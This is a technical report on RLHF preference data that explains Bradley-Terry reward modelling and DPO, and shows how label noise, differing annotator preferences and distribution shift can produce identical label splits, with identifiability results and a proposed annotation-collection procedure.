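# Telling distribution shift, label noise and differing preferences apart in learning from human feedback

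## How preference data are made, and three ways they mislead

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Most of these judgements are comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. According to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the main reason for using comparisons is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one from scratch. The stored choices are called preference data, and the people who make them are called annotators.

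A stored choice shows which answer an annotator picked, but not why. The annotator may have made a mistake, or may have a taste that many other people don't share. Or the choice may be sound, but the model may later serve different people with different questions. Developers have remedies for each of these problems, but using the remedy for one problem to treat another can do harm.

### From a choice to a trained model

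One of Liu and colleagues' examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered with a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised checking a recent source because political positions change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The dataset stores this comparison as a triple: the prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_w$ (winner) and the rejected answer $y_l$ (loser).

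Collection methods vary widely. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The clips were one to two seconds long, and each pair took three to five seconds to judge. Contractors could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the researchers left the pair out. For language models, Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and the eight-point scale of Anthropic's early work, which has no tie. Anthropic reduced the eight points to a win or loss before training. Professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, often through vendors who deliver it in weekly batches. Many teams new to the field use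 an AI model's judgements instead of human data.

Learning from wins and losses requires some assumption about how choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, its reward $r$, and makes the chance of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

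Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the annotator picks $y_1$ over $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The annotator picks $y_1$ 50% of the time when the two rewards are equal, 73% when the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward.

A reward model is a model that learns to predict these scores. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the output layer with one that gives a single number, and then train it to minimise

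$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset and $\phi$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The loss is small when the model scores chosen answers well above rejected ones. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what this training converges to. The preference information in the data is, for each pair, the probability that one answer beats the other. Training finds the Bradley-Terry model that comes closest to those probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that turn up more often. So if 70% of labels on a pair favour one answer, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85, whatever it was that produced the 70%.

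In classic RLHF a reinforcement-learning step then adjusts the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the version from before this step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a language model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under the penalised objective is

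$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward shows that it equals $\beta$ times the sum of two logarithms. One is the logarithm of the model's probability for the answer divided by the reference model's, and the other is $\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the margin:

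$$m = \beta\,\big(\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big]$$

This is direct preference optimization (DPO). The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$, divided by the probability that the reference model gives it, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the language model itself. Every margin starts at zero, because training starts from the reference model. The margin becomes positive if the model moves towards the recorded winner and negative if it moves towards the loser.

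The margin also determines how much each pair influences the model during training. In the gradient of the DPO loss, a pair has weight $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.95 at a margin of −3 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. The pairs with the most influence are therefore those where the model's preference contradicts the label. Developers want this if the label is right, but if it is wrong, the mistake gets the most weight. Distrusting every pair with a high loss isn't a solution because, as *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) points out, a high loss can also come from a correct label on a difficult comparison.

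### The chain behind a label

To place the three problems it helps to write down how a label comes about. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, use three steps: a prompt, a pair of answers, and a preference between them. There are no individual people in that description. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to the usual picture of a single human with a single reward function, and propose drawing the humans from a population, each judging in some particular context. With people added, and with the recording of the choice as a step of its own, the chain has five links:

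1. A prompt $x$ arrives from some distribution of prompts.
2. One or more models produce a pair of answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$.
3. An annotator $z$ comes from some pool of people.
4. That person has a preference, which is the probability $p_z$ that they would choose $y_1$ when judging with care and understanding.
5. The dataset receives a label, which either matches that careful choice or reverses it.

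**Label noise** occurs between the fourth and fifth links. The flip rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a label reverses the choice the person would have made with care and understanding. Casper and colleagues list causes such as boredom, time pressure and fading attention, and note that employers often pay evaluators per example, which rewards speed over care. Ignorance also causes label noise. An annotator who has not followed South African politics might pick "Jacob Zuma" because it is short and direct, but would choose differently after looking it up.

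Noise in this sense need not be random. Casper and colleagues warn that annotators can make the same mistakes, and Lambert lists several weaknesses they share, including a liking for long answers, flattery and good opening lines. Adding annotators doesn't cancel an error they all make. Even when errors are independent, collecting more data doesn't reduce the fraction of wrong labels, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) starts from that premise.

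**Preference heterogeneity** arises at the fourth link, where $p_z$ depends on who $z$ is. Two people who both know who the president is can still disagree about whether the advice to check a recent source is useful or tiresome, and they would disagree again if asked next week. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined disagreements in two preference datasets by hand and traced many of them to sensible causes such as formatting, personal taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. Nobody has made a mistake in such cases, and a single reward function can represent only some average of people's preferences.

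**Distribution shift** is a difference between training and deployment, and it can affect any of the first four links:

- Prompts: Casper and colleagues note that the conversations collected for training need not match any particular distribution well.
- Answers: Lambert stresses collecting comparisons on the outputs of the model being trained, or a close relative, because models differ in how they write. Rafailov and colleagues met this problem with public datasets. When the model that had produced the answers was unavailable, they first trained a reference model on the chosen answers to reduce the mismatch.
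- People: by OpenAI's own account, as Casper and colleagues relate, roughly half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old. Users of a worldwide product are a different crowd.
- Preferences: the same people can come to want something else. A label in favour of "Cyril Ramaphosa" was right on the day, and goes stale once the presidency changes hands.

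If flips are equally likely for everybody and in both directions, the share of labels favouring $y_1$ on a given pair is

$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\bar{p}$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average of $p_z$ over the annotators. Noise enters through $\varepsilon$. Heterogeneity disappears into the average. Shift does not appear at all, since the formula describes only the training data, and shift is a relation between those data and something else.

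### Disagreement that needs no explanation

A dataset can contain a lot of disagreement without having any of the three problems. Someone who finds two answers almost equally good may pick the first on Monday and the second on Thursday, and neither choice is a mistake. This is called choice randomness, and the Bradley-Terry model already allows for it by giving each answer a probability near 50% of being chosen.

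Easy pairs show the difference between choice randomness and label noise. Choice randomness fades as the gap in reward grows, and at a gap of 6 the formula gives the worse answer only about a 0.25% chance of being chosen. But people misclick on easy pairs too. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human responds uniformly at random, reasoning that human error does not fall to zero however large the gap. Half of those random responses pick the better answer anyway, so the assumption amounts to a 5% flip rate.

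*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference learning on simulated robots, separates choice randomness from labelling errors in its artificial annotators. One setting controls how consistently the annotator picks the segment of behaviour with the higher reward, from choosing at random to always picking it. Another reverses the finished choice with a fixed probability, 10% in the tests, and others make the annotator skip pairs or declare ties. The two learning algorithms tested did fairly well with perfect labels, ties and skipped pairs, but often did badly with reversed labels or with randomness in the choices. Choice randomness therefore makes learning harder even though it involves no errors to correct, because the learner needs more comparisons to work out which segment has the higher reward.

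Interfaces can add to label noise. If the form has no button for a tie, a person who sees no difference between two responses has to pick one, and that choice looks like a real preference in the data.

Telling the sources apart in one person's answers can be hard. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons across sessions spread over up to two weeks. The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time on average. They did so more often on cases with many trade-offs, as we would expect if choices are partly random. But for some participants the pattern of decisions also changed, for instance because they came to rely on fewer features of the patients. Such a change could be label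 noise, if the person is tired and skipping part of the form, or a real change in preferences, if they have thought it over and now see the matter differently. In the second case, a model trained on the old answers suffers from distribution shift. Keswani and colleagues want alignment methods to follow changes in preferences and ignore noise, and I think most people would agree, but a list of choices alone doesn't show which has occurred.

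### One dataset, three worlds

Annotators might compare a short answer with a long one for prompts that ask what a word means, with 70% of the labels favouring the short answer and 30% the long one. Even if everyone's preference is strong, so that randomness in their choices plays no part, at least three different situations could produce these labels.

| World | Where the 30% comes from | Future users who get what they prefer if the model always answers briefly | What the developer should do |
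|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone prefers short answers; 30% of labels are flipped | 100% | Correct for the flips and answer briefly |
| B | 30% of people prefer long answers; no label is wrong | 70% | Keep every label, find out which users prefer long answers, and give them those |
| C | 30% of annotators prefer long answers and no label is wrong, but 70% of future users prefer them | 30% | Collect or reweight data to match future users, and make long answers the default |

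Standard training gives the same model in all three worlds. The fitted gap in reward is 0.85. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a reference model that gives the two answers equally often, the optimum of the DPO loss gives the short answer about 4,800 times for every long one, rather than 70% of the time. This suits the users in world A, but nearly a third of users in world B and more than two thirds in world C almost never see the answer they prefer.

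A developer who wrongly assumes world A will want to discount or reverse the 30% of labels that favour long answers. In world B, this removes the only evidence that the minority exists, and in world C it makes the model even more confident in the wrong default. A developer who wrongly assumes world B might build a profile for users who prefer long answers, which in world A would be based only on labelling errors. In world C, a developer who knows the future mix of users can easily correct for the shift by weighting labels for the long answer by 7/3 and labels for the short one by 3/7, which reverses the 70/30 split. Without information from outside the dataset, the developer could not know to do this.

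World C also contains heterogeneity, since its annotators disagree among themselves. It differs from world B in that the mix of people changes, but the two worlds have identical training data. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that worlds A and B can't be told apart from their labels either, if each label comes from an anonymous person who answers once.

### The same words for different things

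Papers make these distinctions differently. Older work on annotation treated nearly all disagreement as noise. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) describes the two standard responses as taking a majority vote and discarding the items on which annotators disagreed. Plank instead uses "human label variation" for plausible differences, whether they come from ambiguity, uncertainty, subjective judgement or several correct answers, and reserves "error" for things like slips of attention. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) goes further and argues that datasets should preserve such variation for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself). Human label variation is broader than preference heterogeneity because it also includes one person's uncertainty about a hard case.

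*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still groups annotators' disagreements with their mistakes and flipped labels as noisy labels when it introduces a method for correcting flipped labels. A reader who took this grouping literally would apply the correction in world B.

Kim and colleagues draw the boundary differently. Their method, DPO-PRO, guards against uncertainty about the preference distribution, and they count errors by AI judges, human subjectivity, inconsistency and changes over time all as noise in that distribution. They argue that more data reduces the uncertainty about prompts and answers but is unlikely to settle what people prefer. That is a fair point, but more data of the right kind, from named annotators or future users, would resolve much of this uncertainty in worlds B and C. They also use these terms loosely in their main experiment, where they took a reward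 model's preference probabilities as the truth and trained on a version that reversed them at a fixed rate. They call this both a shift in preferences between training and evaluation and label switching, but on the chain above it is only label noise.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, start from shift and sort it into three levels: the mix of groups, the prompts within a group, and the preferences within a group. They class both noisy and pluralistic feedback as the third, "preference-level shift". This makes some sense, because a flipped label does make the training labels differ from the ones a developer would want, but the correction needed can go in either direction. In world A the true share of people who prefer the short answer is 100%, and in world C the share among future users is 30%. Robust methods of this type guard against a range of possible distributions around the training data,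 called the ambiguity set. A range of 40 percentage points either side of a recorded 70% includes both values, but it doesn't show whether the developer should move up or down.

From here on, this report defines its terms by the chain. A reversed label is label noise, even where researchers call it shift, and a lasting difference between people is heterogeneity, even where they call it noise. Shift means that something differs between training and deployment, whether or not the training labels are correct. For published experiments, the safest way to decide which term applies is to check whether the researchers reversed labels, mixed people with different tastes, or tested on prompts, answers or people that the training set lacked.

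## What comparisons can reveal, and what else must be collected

Worlds A, B and C all produce a 70/30 split, and more labels of the same kind would only confirm that split. Statisticians treat this as a problem of identifiability. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls a model of choice identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of choices generated by it would contain enough information to recover the reward function behind them, or one that leads to the same behaviour. If two explanations generate the same choices, collecting more of those choices cannot show which is correct.

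Identifiability also depends on how people choose. Knox and colleagues proved that comparisons between clips of behaviour may not determine the reward function if people go by the total reward in each clip, as is usually assumed, and choose without any randomness. The intuition is that, under the Bradley-Terry model, a larger majority for one of two answers means a larger reward gap between them. If people always picked the better answer, the majority would be 100% whatever the gap, so the data would not reveal the gap's size. Preference learning therefore needs some randomness in the choices, even though flipped labels and mixed populations can look the same in the data.

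### Three quantities behind one percentage

Pukdee and colleagues showed that comparison data encode only the probability of each choice. Saravanan and colleagues therefore examine which populations could have produced a given probability, taking one question (a prompt with a fixed pair of answers) at a time.

A response is +1 if the annotator prefers the first answer, −1 if they prefer the second, and 0 if they express no strict preference, which might mean a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare. Each annotator has a type $z$, which covers everything about them that stays the same between occasions, such as their values, taste in style or reading of the instructions. Two numbers describe how a person of type $z$ responds. One is $a(z)$, the probability of a 0, and the other is their lean $m(z)$, the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1. Someone who always prefers the first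 answer has a lean of 1, and someone who prefers the first 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time has a lean of 0.4.

Three quantities then describe the whole population:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m(Z)], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}[m(Z)], \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a(Z)]$$

The average direction of preference is $\mu$. Persistent disagreement is $\tau$, the variance of the lean from person to person. It differs from the variance of the labels, which also includes each person's wavering. The share of responses with no strict preference behind them is $\alpha$.

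The model has no separate flip rate because an independent flip is one more source of randomness within a person. In world A the flips give everyone the same lean of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, so $\tau$ is zero.

Most preference datasets record one anonymous forced choice per person. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a person with no preference chooses by tossing a fair coin. The probability that a label favors the first answer is then $(1+\mu)/2$, so if 70% of labels favor it, $\mu$ is 0.4. Neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$ appears in the formula, so these labels cannot be used to estimate either.

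### What a 70/30 split leaves open

The labels do set limits. For a given $\mu$, the possible values are exactly those that satisfy

$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

Both limits hold because a person who has no preference a fraction $a$ of the time can't lean either way by more than $1-a$. Averaging this over people gives the limit on $\alpha$. A lean is at most 1 in size, so its square is no larger than its size and is therefore also at most $1-a$. The average squared lean is $\tau + \mu^2$, which therefore can't exceed $1-\alpha$, and this gives the limit on $\tau$.

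Every combination within these limits is possible. A population of identical people has $\tau = 0$. $\tau$ reaches the upper limit in a population made up of people who always pick the first answer, people who always pick the second, and people who never have a preference. Mixing these two populations gives every value in between.

With $\mu$ at 0.4, $\alpha$ can be anything from 0 to 0.6 and $\tau$ anything from 0 to $0.84 - \alpha$. World A has $\tau = 0$ and $\alpha = 0$, while worlds B and C have $\tau = 0.84$ and $\alpha = 0$. A fourth world, D, is at another corner of the region, with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.24$. In world D, 40% of people firmly prefer the short answer, 60% don't care, and nobody prefers the long answer. The coin tosses of the indifferent people add 30 percentage points to each side, so the dataset is again split 70/30.

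Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test can tell worlds A and B apart. Any given set of anonymous labels is equally likely in the two worlds, so a test must return "world B" equally often in both. If it does so 10% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time in world A and 90% of the time in world B. The two error rates always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher, which is no better than a coin toss. This holds for any number of labels and questions.

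The same argument applies to decisions. The paper considers three: treating the disagreement as error (denoise), keeping it and serving people differently (personalise), and asking for more feedback or abstaining (query). If two worlds with the same labels require different decisions, any rule based on those labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

The proof allows preferences to vary freely from one question to the next. Any method for separating errors from tastes in anonymous labels must therefore rely on an added assumption, such as that similar questions divide people in similar ways. This assumption may be reasonable, but the labels can't confirm it.

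Assuming that people without a preference choose by a fair coin is optimistic, because they may tend to click on the left-hand answer or on the one that takes less time to read. Saravanan and colleagues show in an appendix that the labels then determine only the sum $\mu + c\,\alpha$, where $c$ runs from −1 to 1 and measures the bias of the coin. If $c is unknown, a 70/30 split in favor of the short answer is compatible with any $\mu$ from −0.3 to 0.7. At $\mu = -0.3$, 30% of people prefer the long answer and the other 70% have no preference but click on the short one, so most labels favor an answer that nobody prefers. Showing the answers in random order would turn a habit of clicking on the left into a fair coin, but it would not correct a habit of clicking on the shorter text.

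### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions recover $\tau$. The probability that two labels on a question differ depends on who gave them:

$$D_{\text{different people}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2}$$

The gap between the two rates is exactly $\tau/2$. Labels from two strangers are independent, so the average of their product is $\mu^2$. Two labels from one person share that person's lean, $m(z)$. If they are otherwise independent, their product averages $m(z)^2$ for that person and $\mu^2 + \tau$ over the population.

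In the 70/30 example, two different people disagree with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$ in every world. In world A, one person asked twice also gives two different labels 42% of the time, because each answer can be flipped independently. In world B, people never contradict themselves. The gap between the two disagreement rates is therefore 0 in world A, where $\tau$ is 0, and 42 percentage points in world B, where $\tau$ is 0.84.

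The table adds world D and two more worlds that share the 70/30 split. The last column shows the expected error rate on test items with an indisputable right answer, assuming people are as careless with those items as with all the others.

| World | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | $\tau$ | "No preference", if the form allows it | Errors on items with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
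| A: everyone prefers short, 30% of labels flipped | 42% | 42% | 0 | 0% | 30% |
| B and C: 30% of annotators prefer long | 42% | 0% | 0.84 | 0% | 0% |
| D: 40% prefer short, 60% don't care | 42% | 30% | 0.24 | 60% | 0% |
| E: 25% prefer long, 10% of labels flipped | 42% | 18% | 0.48 | 0% | 10% |
| F: everyone slightly prefers short | 42% | 42% | 0 | Perhaps many | 0% |

World E is probably closer to real data than A or B, since it has both errors and differences in taste. If tastes are firm, all of the self-contradiction comes from flips, so a developer can use it to calculate the flip rate. A flip rate $\varepsilon$ makes a person contradict themselves with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so 18% self-contradiction corresponds to a flip rate of 10%. Correcting the 70% for flips gives $(0.70 - 0.10)/0.80 = 75\%$ who really prefer the short answer.

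Flips also hide some of the heterogeneity. Without them, the 75/25 split in world E would have a $\tau$ of 0.75 instead of the measured 0.48. A flip rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies every lean by $1-2\varepsilon$ and therefore $\tau$ by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 0.64 at a 10% flip rate and 0.04 at 40%. In a very noisy dataset, a small $\tau$ is weak evidence that people agree.

World F shows that $\tau = 0$ does not prove error. Everyone in world F has the same small reward gap of 0.85, so all of the disagreement comes from random choice, but repeated questions give the same result as in world A. Saravanan and colleagues would recommend denoising in both, although world F has no wrong labels to correct. Items with known answers distinguish the two worlds, because people in world F get easy questions right.

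### What annotator identities add

The quantity $\tau$ measures how much people differ in their choices, but a developer may also want to know how strongly they feel. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, take the average reward across user types as the right target for a single model that has to serve everybody. One reason is their proof that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards ranks the answers the same way whatever constant is added to each person's rewards. This matters because comparisons don't reveal those constants, which can differ between people.

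They also prove that nobody can learn this ranking from anonymous comparisons, whether choices follow Bradley-Terry or any other continuous choice model. One of their examples, which they use to criticise DPO, shows why. Everyone gives answer 1 a reward of 0.5. Ninety per cent of people give answer 2 a reward of 1, but the other ten per cent find it offensive and give it −10. Answer 1 therefore has the higher average reward, 0.5 against −0.1. Yet 56% of the labels favour answer 2, because the majority picks it 62% of the time and the comparisons don't record how strongly the minority objects. The labels would be split the same way if everyone mildly preferred answer 2, by a gap of 0.24, but then answer 2 would have the higher average reward. Standard training instead ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats an alternative drawn from the comparison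 data.

One could object to averaging rewards at all, because it assumes that a gap of 10 means the same for one person as for another, and people disagree about whether such comparisons make sense. Shirali and colleagues accept that how to combine preferences is a social and political choice. But the impossibility matters even to someone who rejects averaging, because any rule that gives weight to strong objections requires a measure of their strength.

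A less ambitious goal is to estimate how much the reward gap varies between people. Anonymous data don't allow that either, at least for M-estimators, the broad class of methods that fit a model by minimising an average loss over data points. But two labels from the same person are enough. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict the chance that one person picks the second answer in both of two comparisons. They then give the model the same comparison twice, which yields an estimate $J_1$, and once more with the answers swapped in one copy, which yields $J_2$. The variance of the reward gap is approximately

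$$V = \frac{J_1 - (J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\Delta\bar r)^2}$$

where $\Delta\bar r$ is the average reward gap and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. If $p_z$ is the probability that a person of type $z$ picks the second answer, $J_1$ estimates the average of $p_z^2$ and $J_1 + J_2$ estimates the average of $p_z$. The numerator is therefore the variance of $p_z$ between people. When everyone has a strict preference this is just $\tau/4$, or 0.21 in world B. Dividing by the squared slope converts it from choice probabilities to rewards.

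The two comparisons in a training pair can have different prompts, so a dataset with annotator identifiers already contains suitable pairs, and nobody has to answer the same question twice. However, the developer has to trust the fitted model to generalize from one prompt to another.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask which kinds of people a population contains and in what proportions. In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, such as relevance or style, and the weights vary between people. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite, each answer in any pair gets 50% of the votes, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. One two-way comparison per person can't distinguish these two populations, however many people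 take part.

The proposed solution is to show three answers and ask for the best. ("Ternary" preferences here means choices among three answers, not comparisons that allow ties.) Suppose the answers are short, medium and long, and half the population strongly prefers longer answers while the other half strongly prefers shorter ones. All three pairs still split evenly. But if each step up in length raises the reward by 3 for one half and lowers it by 3 for the other, the medium answer is chosen as best only about 5% of the time. If nobody cared about length, it would be chosen a third of the time.

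The general result that Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics requires that the features vary enough, that the distribution of weights not have extremely heavy tails, and that a person's tastes be unrelated to the prompts and answers they see. Random assignment satisfies the last condition, but logs of real conversations don't, because users write prompts about what they care about. The model must also correctly describe the randomness in people's choices. An annotator who clicks at random looks just like a person whose weights are all zero, so an analyst could mistake carelessness for a taste.

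Identifiability doesn't guarantee good results with a realistic amount of data either. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per user. Their method sorts users into types and trains a model for each. When users chose between two options, the best of these models predicted the preferences of the two opposite personalities with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy. When users chose among three, both figures rose to 58.4%, while accuracy for the third personality fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on plenty of data with the true types known reached 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposite pair. The third option helped where the theory predicts, but most of the gap to these models remained.

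The alternative is to ask each person many different two-way questions. This can reveal an individual's weights, but the number of questions has to grow with the number of weights, and a realistic reward model has very many.

### A collection procedure

A developer can combine these results into a single design that leaves most of the dataset as it is and adds a smaller, separate calibration set.

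1. Store an identifier with every label. A pseudonym is enough, as long as it stays the same across sessions. The time of the label and the order of the answers on the screen are worth storing too.
2. Give the same questions to several people, and assign them at random. This overlap shows how often different people disagree. Without random assignment, a difference between annotators may only reflect a difference between the questions they received.
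3. Ask some people the same question again. The developer should choose these questions at random, since repeating only the contested ones would give a misleading average. A delay and a change in the order of the answers make it harder to remember the first response.
4. Let people say that they have no preference. This measures $\alpha$ directly. Saravanan and colleagues show that a single button reveals only the total, so it helps to have one button for "equally good" and another for "I can't compare these". Developers can train on the ties as well: *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adds them to DPO as a third outcome with its own probability.
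5. Mix in items with known answers. These should be questions on which no reasonable difference in taste could change the choice, such as a correct date against a wrong one. The error rate on them estimates the flip rate, although it is probably too low for difficult questions.
6. Collect a sample from deployment, with prompts that users really send, answers from the current model, and judgements from people who resemble the users.

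Only the deployment sample can separate world B from world C, because $\mu$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ all describe the people who did the labelling.

Saravanan and colleagues propose a simple rule for choosing between treatments. If $\alpha$ is above a threshold, the rule is to ask for richer feedback or abstain. Otherwise, it is to personalise if $\tau$ is above its own threshold and denoise if it isn't. They check $\alpha$ first because it makes little sense to correct or personalise preferences that people don't have. Given world F, a sensible amendment would be to denoise only when the items with known answers also reveal errors.

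### How many labels it takes

Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes that are sufficient for the rule to make the right decision on every question. Let $\Gamma$ be the smallest distance between a true value of $\tau$ or $\alpha$ and its threshold, $Q$ the number of questions, and $\delta$ the acceptable probability of any mistake. Each question then needs

$$n_{\text{repeat}} \ge \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{single}} \ge \frac{128}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{abstain}} \ge \frac{2}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}$$

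where $n_{\text{repeat}}$ counts pairs of labels from the same person, $n_{\text{single}}$ counts ordinary forced choices, and $n_{\text{abstain}}$ counts labels from a form with a "no preference" option.

With a distance of 0.13, a single question and a 5% chance of failure, the formulas require about 9,100 repeat pairs, 36,300 single labels and 570 labels with the option to abstain. For 360 questions, the number of repeat pairs rises to about 20,200 per question, or more than 7 million in total. Measuring $\alpha$ takes far fewer labels than measuring $\tau$, because people report a lack of preference directly, while $\tau$ is a difference between two estimates.

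The paper's simulation used far less, with 360 questions split equally among the three decisions, thresholds of 0.15, and true values at least 0.13 away from them. Each question received 512 single labels, between 2 and 64 repeat pairs, and the same number of labels with the option to abstain. The three groups of questions had the same values of $\mu$, so single labels alone did no better than chance. Adding repeats identified the questions that called for personalising but not those that called for asking again, while adding labels with the option to abstain did the reverse. Only the combination of all three kinds of data recovered all three decisions.

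The simulation and the formulas differ so much partly because the formulas guarantee that every decision is right in the worst case, while the simulation reports the average share of right decisions. A practitioner needs something between the two. By the paper's variance formula, an estimate of $\tau$ from 64 repeat pairs has a standard error of about 0.12 when $\mu$ is 0.4 and $\tau$ is 0.02. That is nearly as large as the distance to the threshold, so mistakes on individual questions would be common. About 150 pairs would be enough to get such a question right 95% of the time, if the developer already knew $\mu$ well.

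A dataset with thousands of prompts and one or two labels each can't supply even 150 repeat pairs for one question, so the developer has to combine data across questions. Suppose two new annotators from a large pool answer each of 1,000 questions, and one of the two answers again a few weeks later. This gives two disagreement rates, one between different people and one between the same person's two answers. Twice the average gap between them estimates the average $\tau$ over all the questions. In a dataset like world A, the 3,000 labels would give a standard error of about 0.04.

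Pooling labels from different questions before comparing them can make people appear to disagree when they agree. Suppose everybody agrees that the first answer is better on one question and the second answer is better on another. Pooling all the labels gives an overall $\mu$ of 0 and perfect consistency in the repeats, so the calculated $\tau$ is 1, its largest possible value, even though nobody disagrees. Comparing labels only within each question and then averaging the results avoids this error.

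Having few labels per question causes another error. The paper's basic estimate subtracts the square of the estimated $\mu$, which makes the result too low by $(1-\mu^2)/n_{\text{single}}$ on average. This hardly matters with 512 labels, but with two labels and a $\mu$ of 0.4 the error is 0.42, half of the true $\tau$ in world B. The difference between the two disagreement rates doesn't have this bias, and the paper also gives a corrected estimate.

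A pooled average requires a random sample of questions and people, but the questions must be alike only if a developer wants to act on the average. An average $\tau$ of 0.2 might mean that people are slightly divided on every question, or deeply divided on a quarter of the questions and agreed on the rest. Only in the second case could a developer personalise that quarter and leave the others alone. Pooling within categories, such as formatting, refusals and factual questions, makes the average more useful as long as the questions in each category divide people in similar ways. The fitted model of Shirali and colleagues makes a similar but more flexible assumption.

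The labels in a pooled estimate aren't all independent, and its margin of error should reflect that. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of people learning to recognise techniques of social influence, the same annotators labelled the same texts before and after the main annotation job. The researchers estimated uncertainty by resampling whole texts 10,000 times, which keeps all the labels on a text together. A developer can use the same method, but with a small pool of annotators should also resample whole people, because one unusual person can affect hundreds of labels.

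### Where repeated questions mislead

Persistent disagreement can come from a misunderstanding rather than a difference in values. Suppose the 30% in world B pick long answers because they have misread the instructions and think the task rewards thoroughness. They will do so every time, so $\tau$ will again be 0.84, but under the definitions used here their labels are noise. A developer who personalised on the basis of $\tau$ would build these people's profiles from their misreading of the instructions. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that $\tau$ can reflect a different interpretation of the task as easily as a different value.

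Asking again with more information can expose such errors, which repeating the same question can't. An annotator who picked "Jacob Zuma" twice may change their mind after seeing a reliable source, while one who finds the advice to check a recent source tiresome probably won't. Clarifying the instructions and asking people for their reasons should also help. These methods take more of an annotator's time than repeating the question, so it makes sense to reserve them for questions where each person answers consistently but people disagree with each other.

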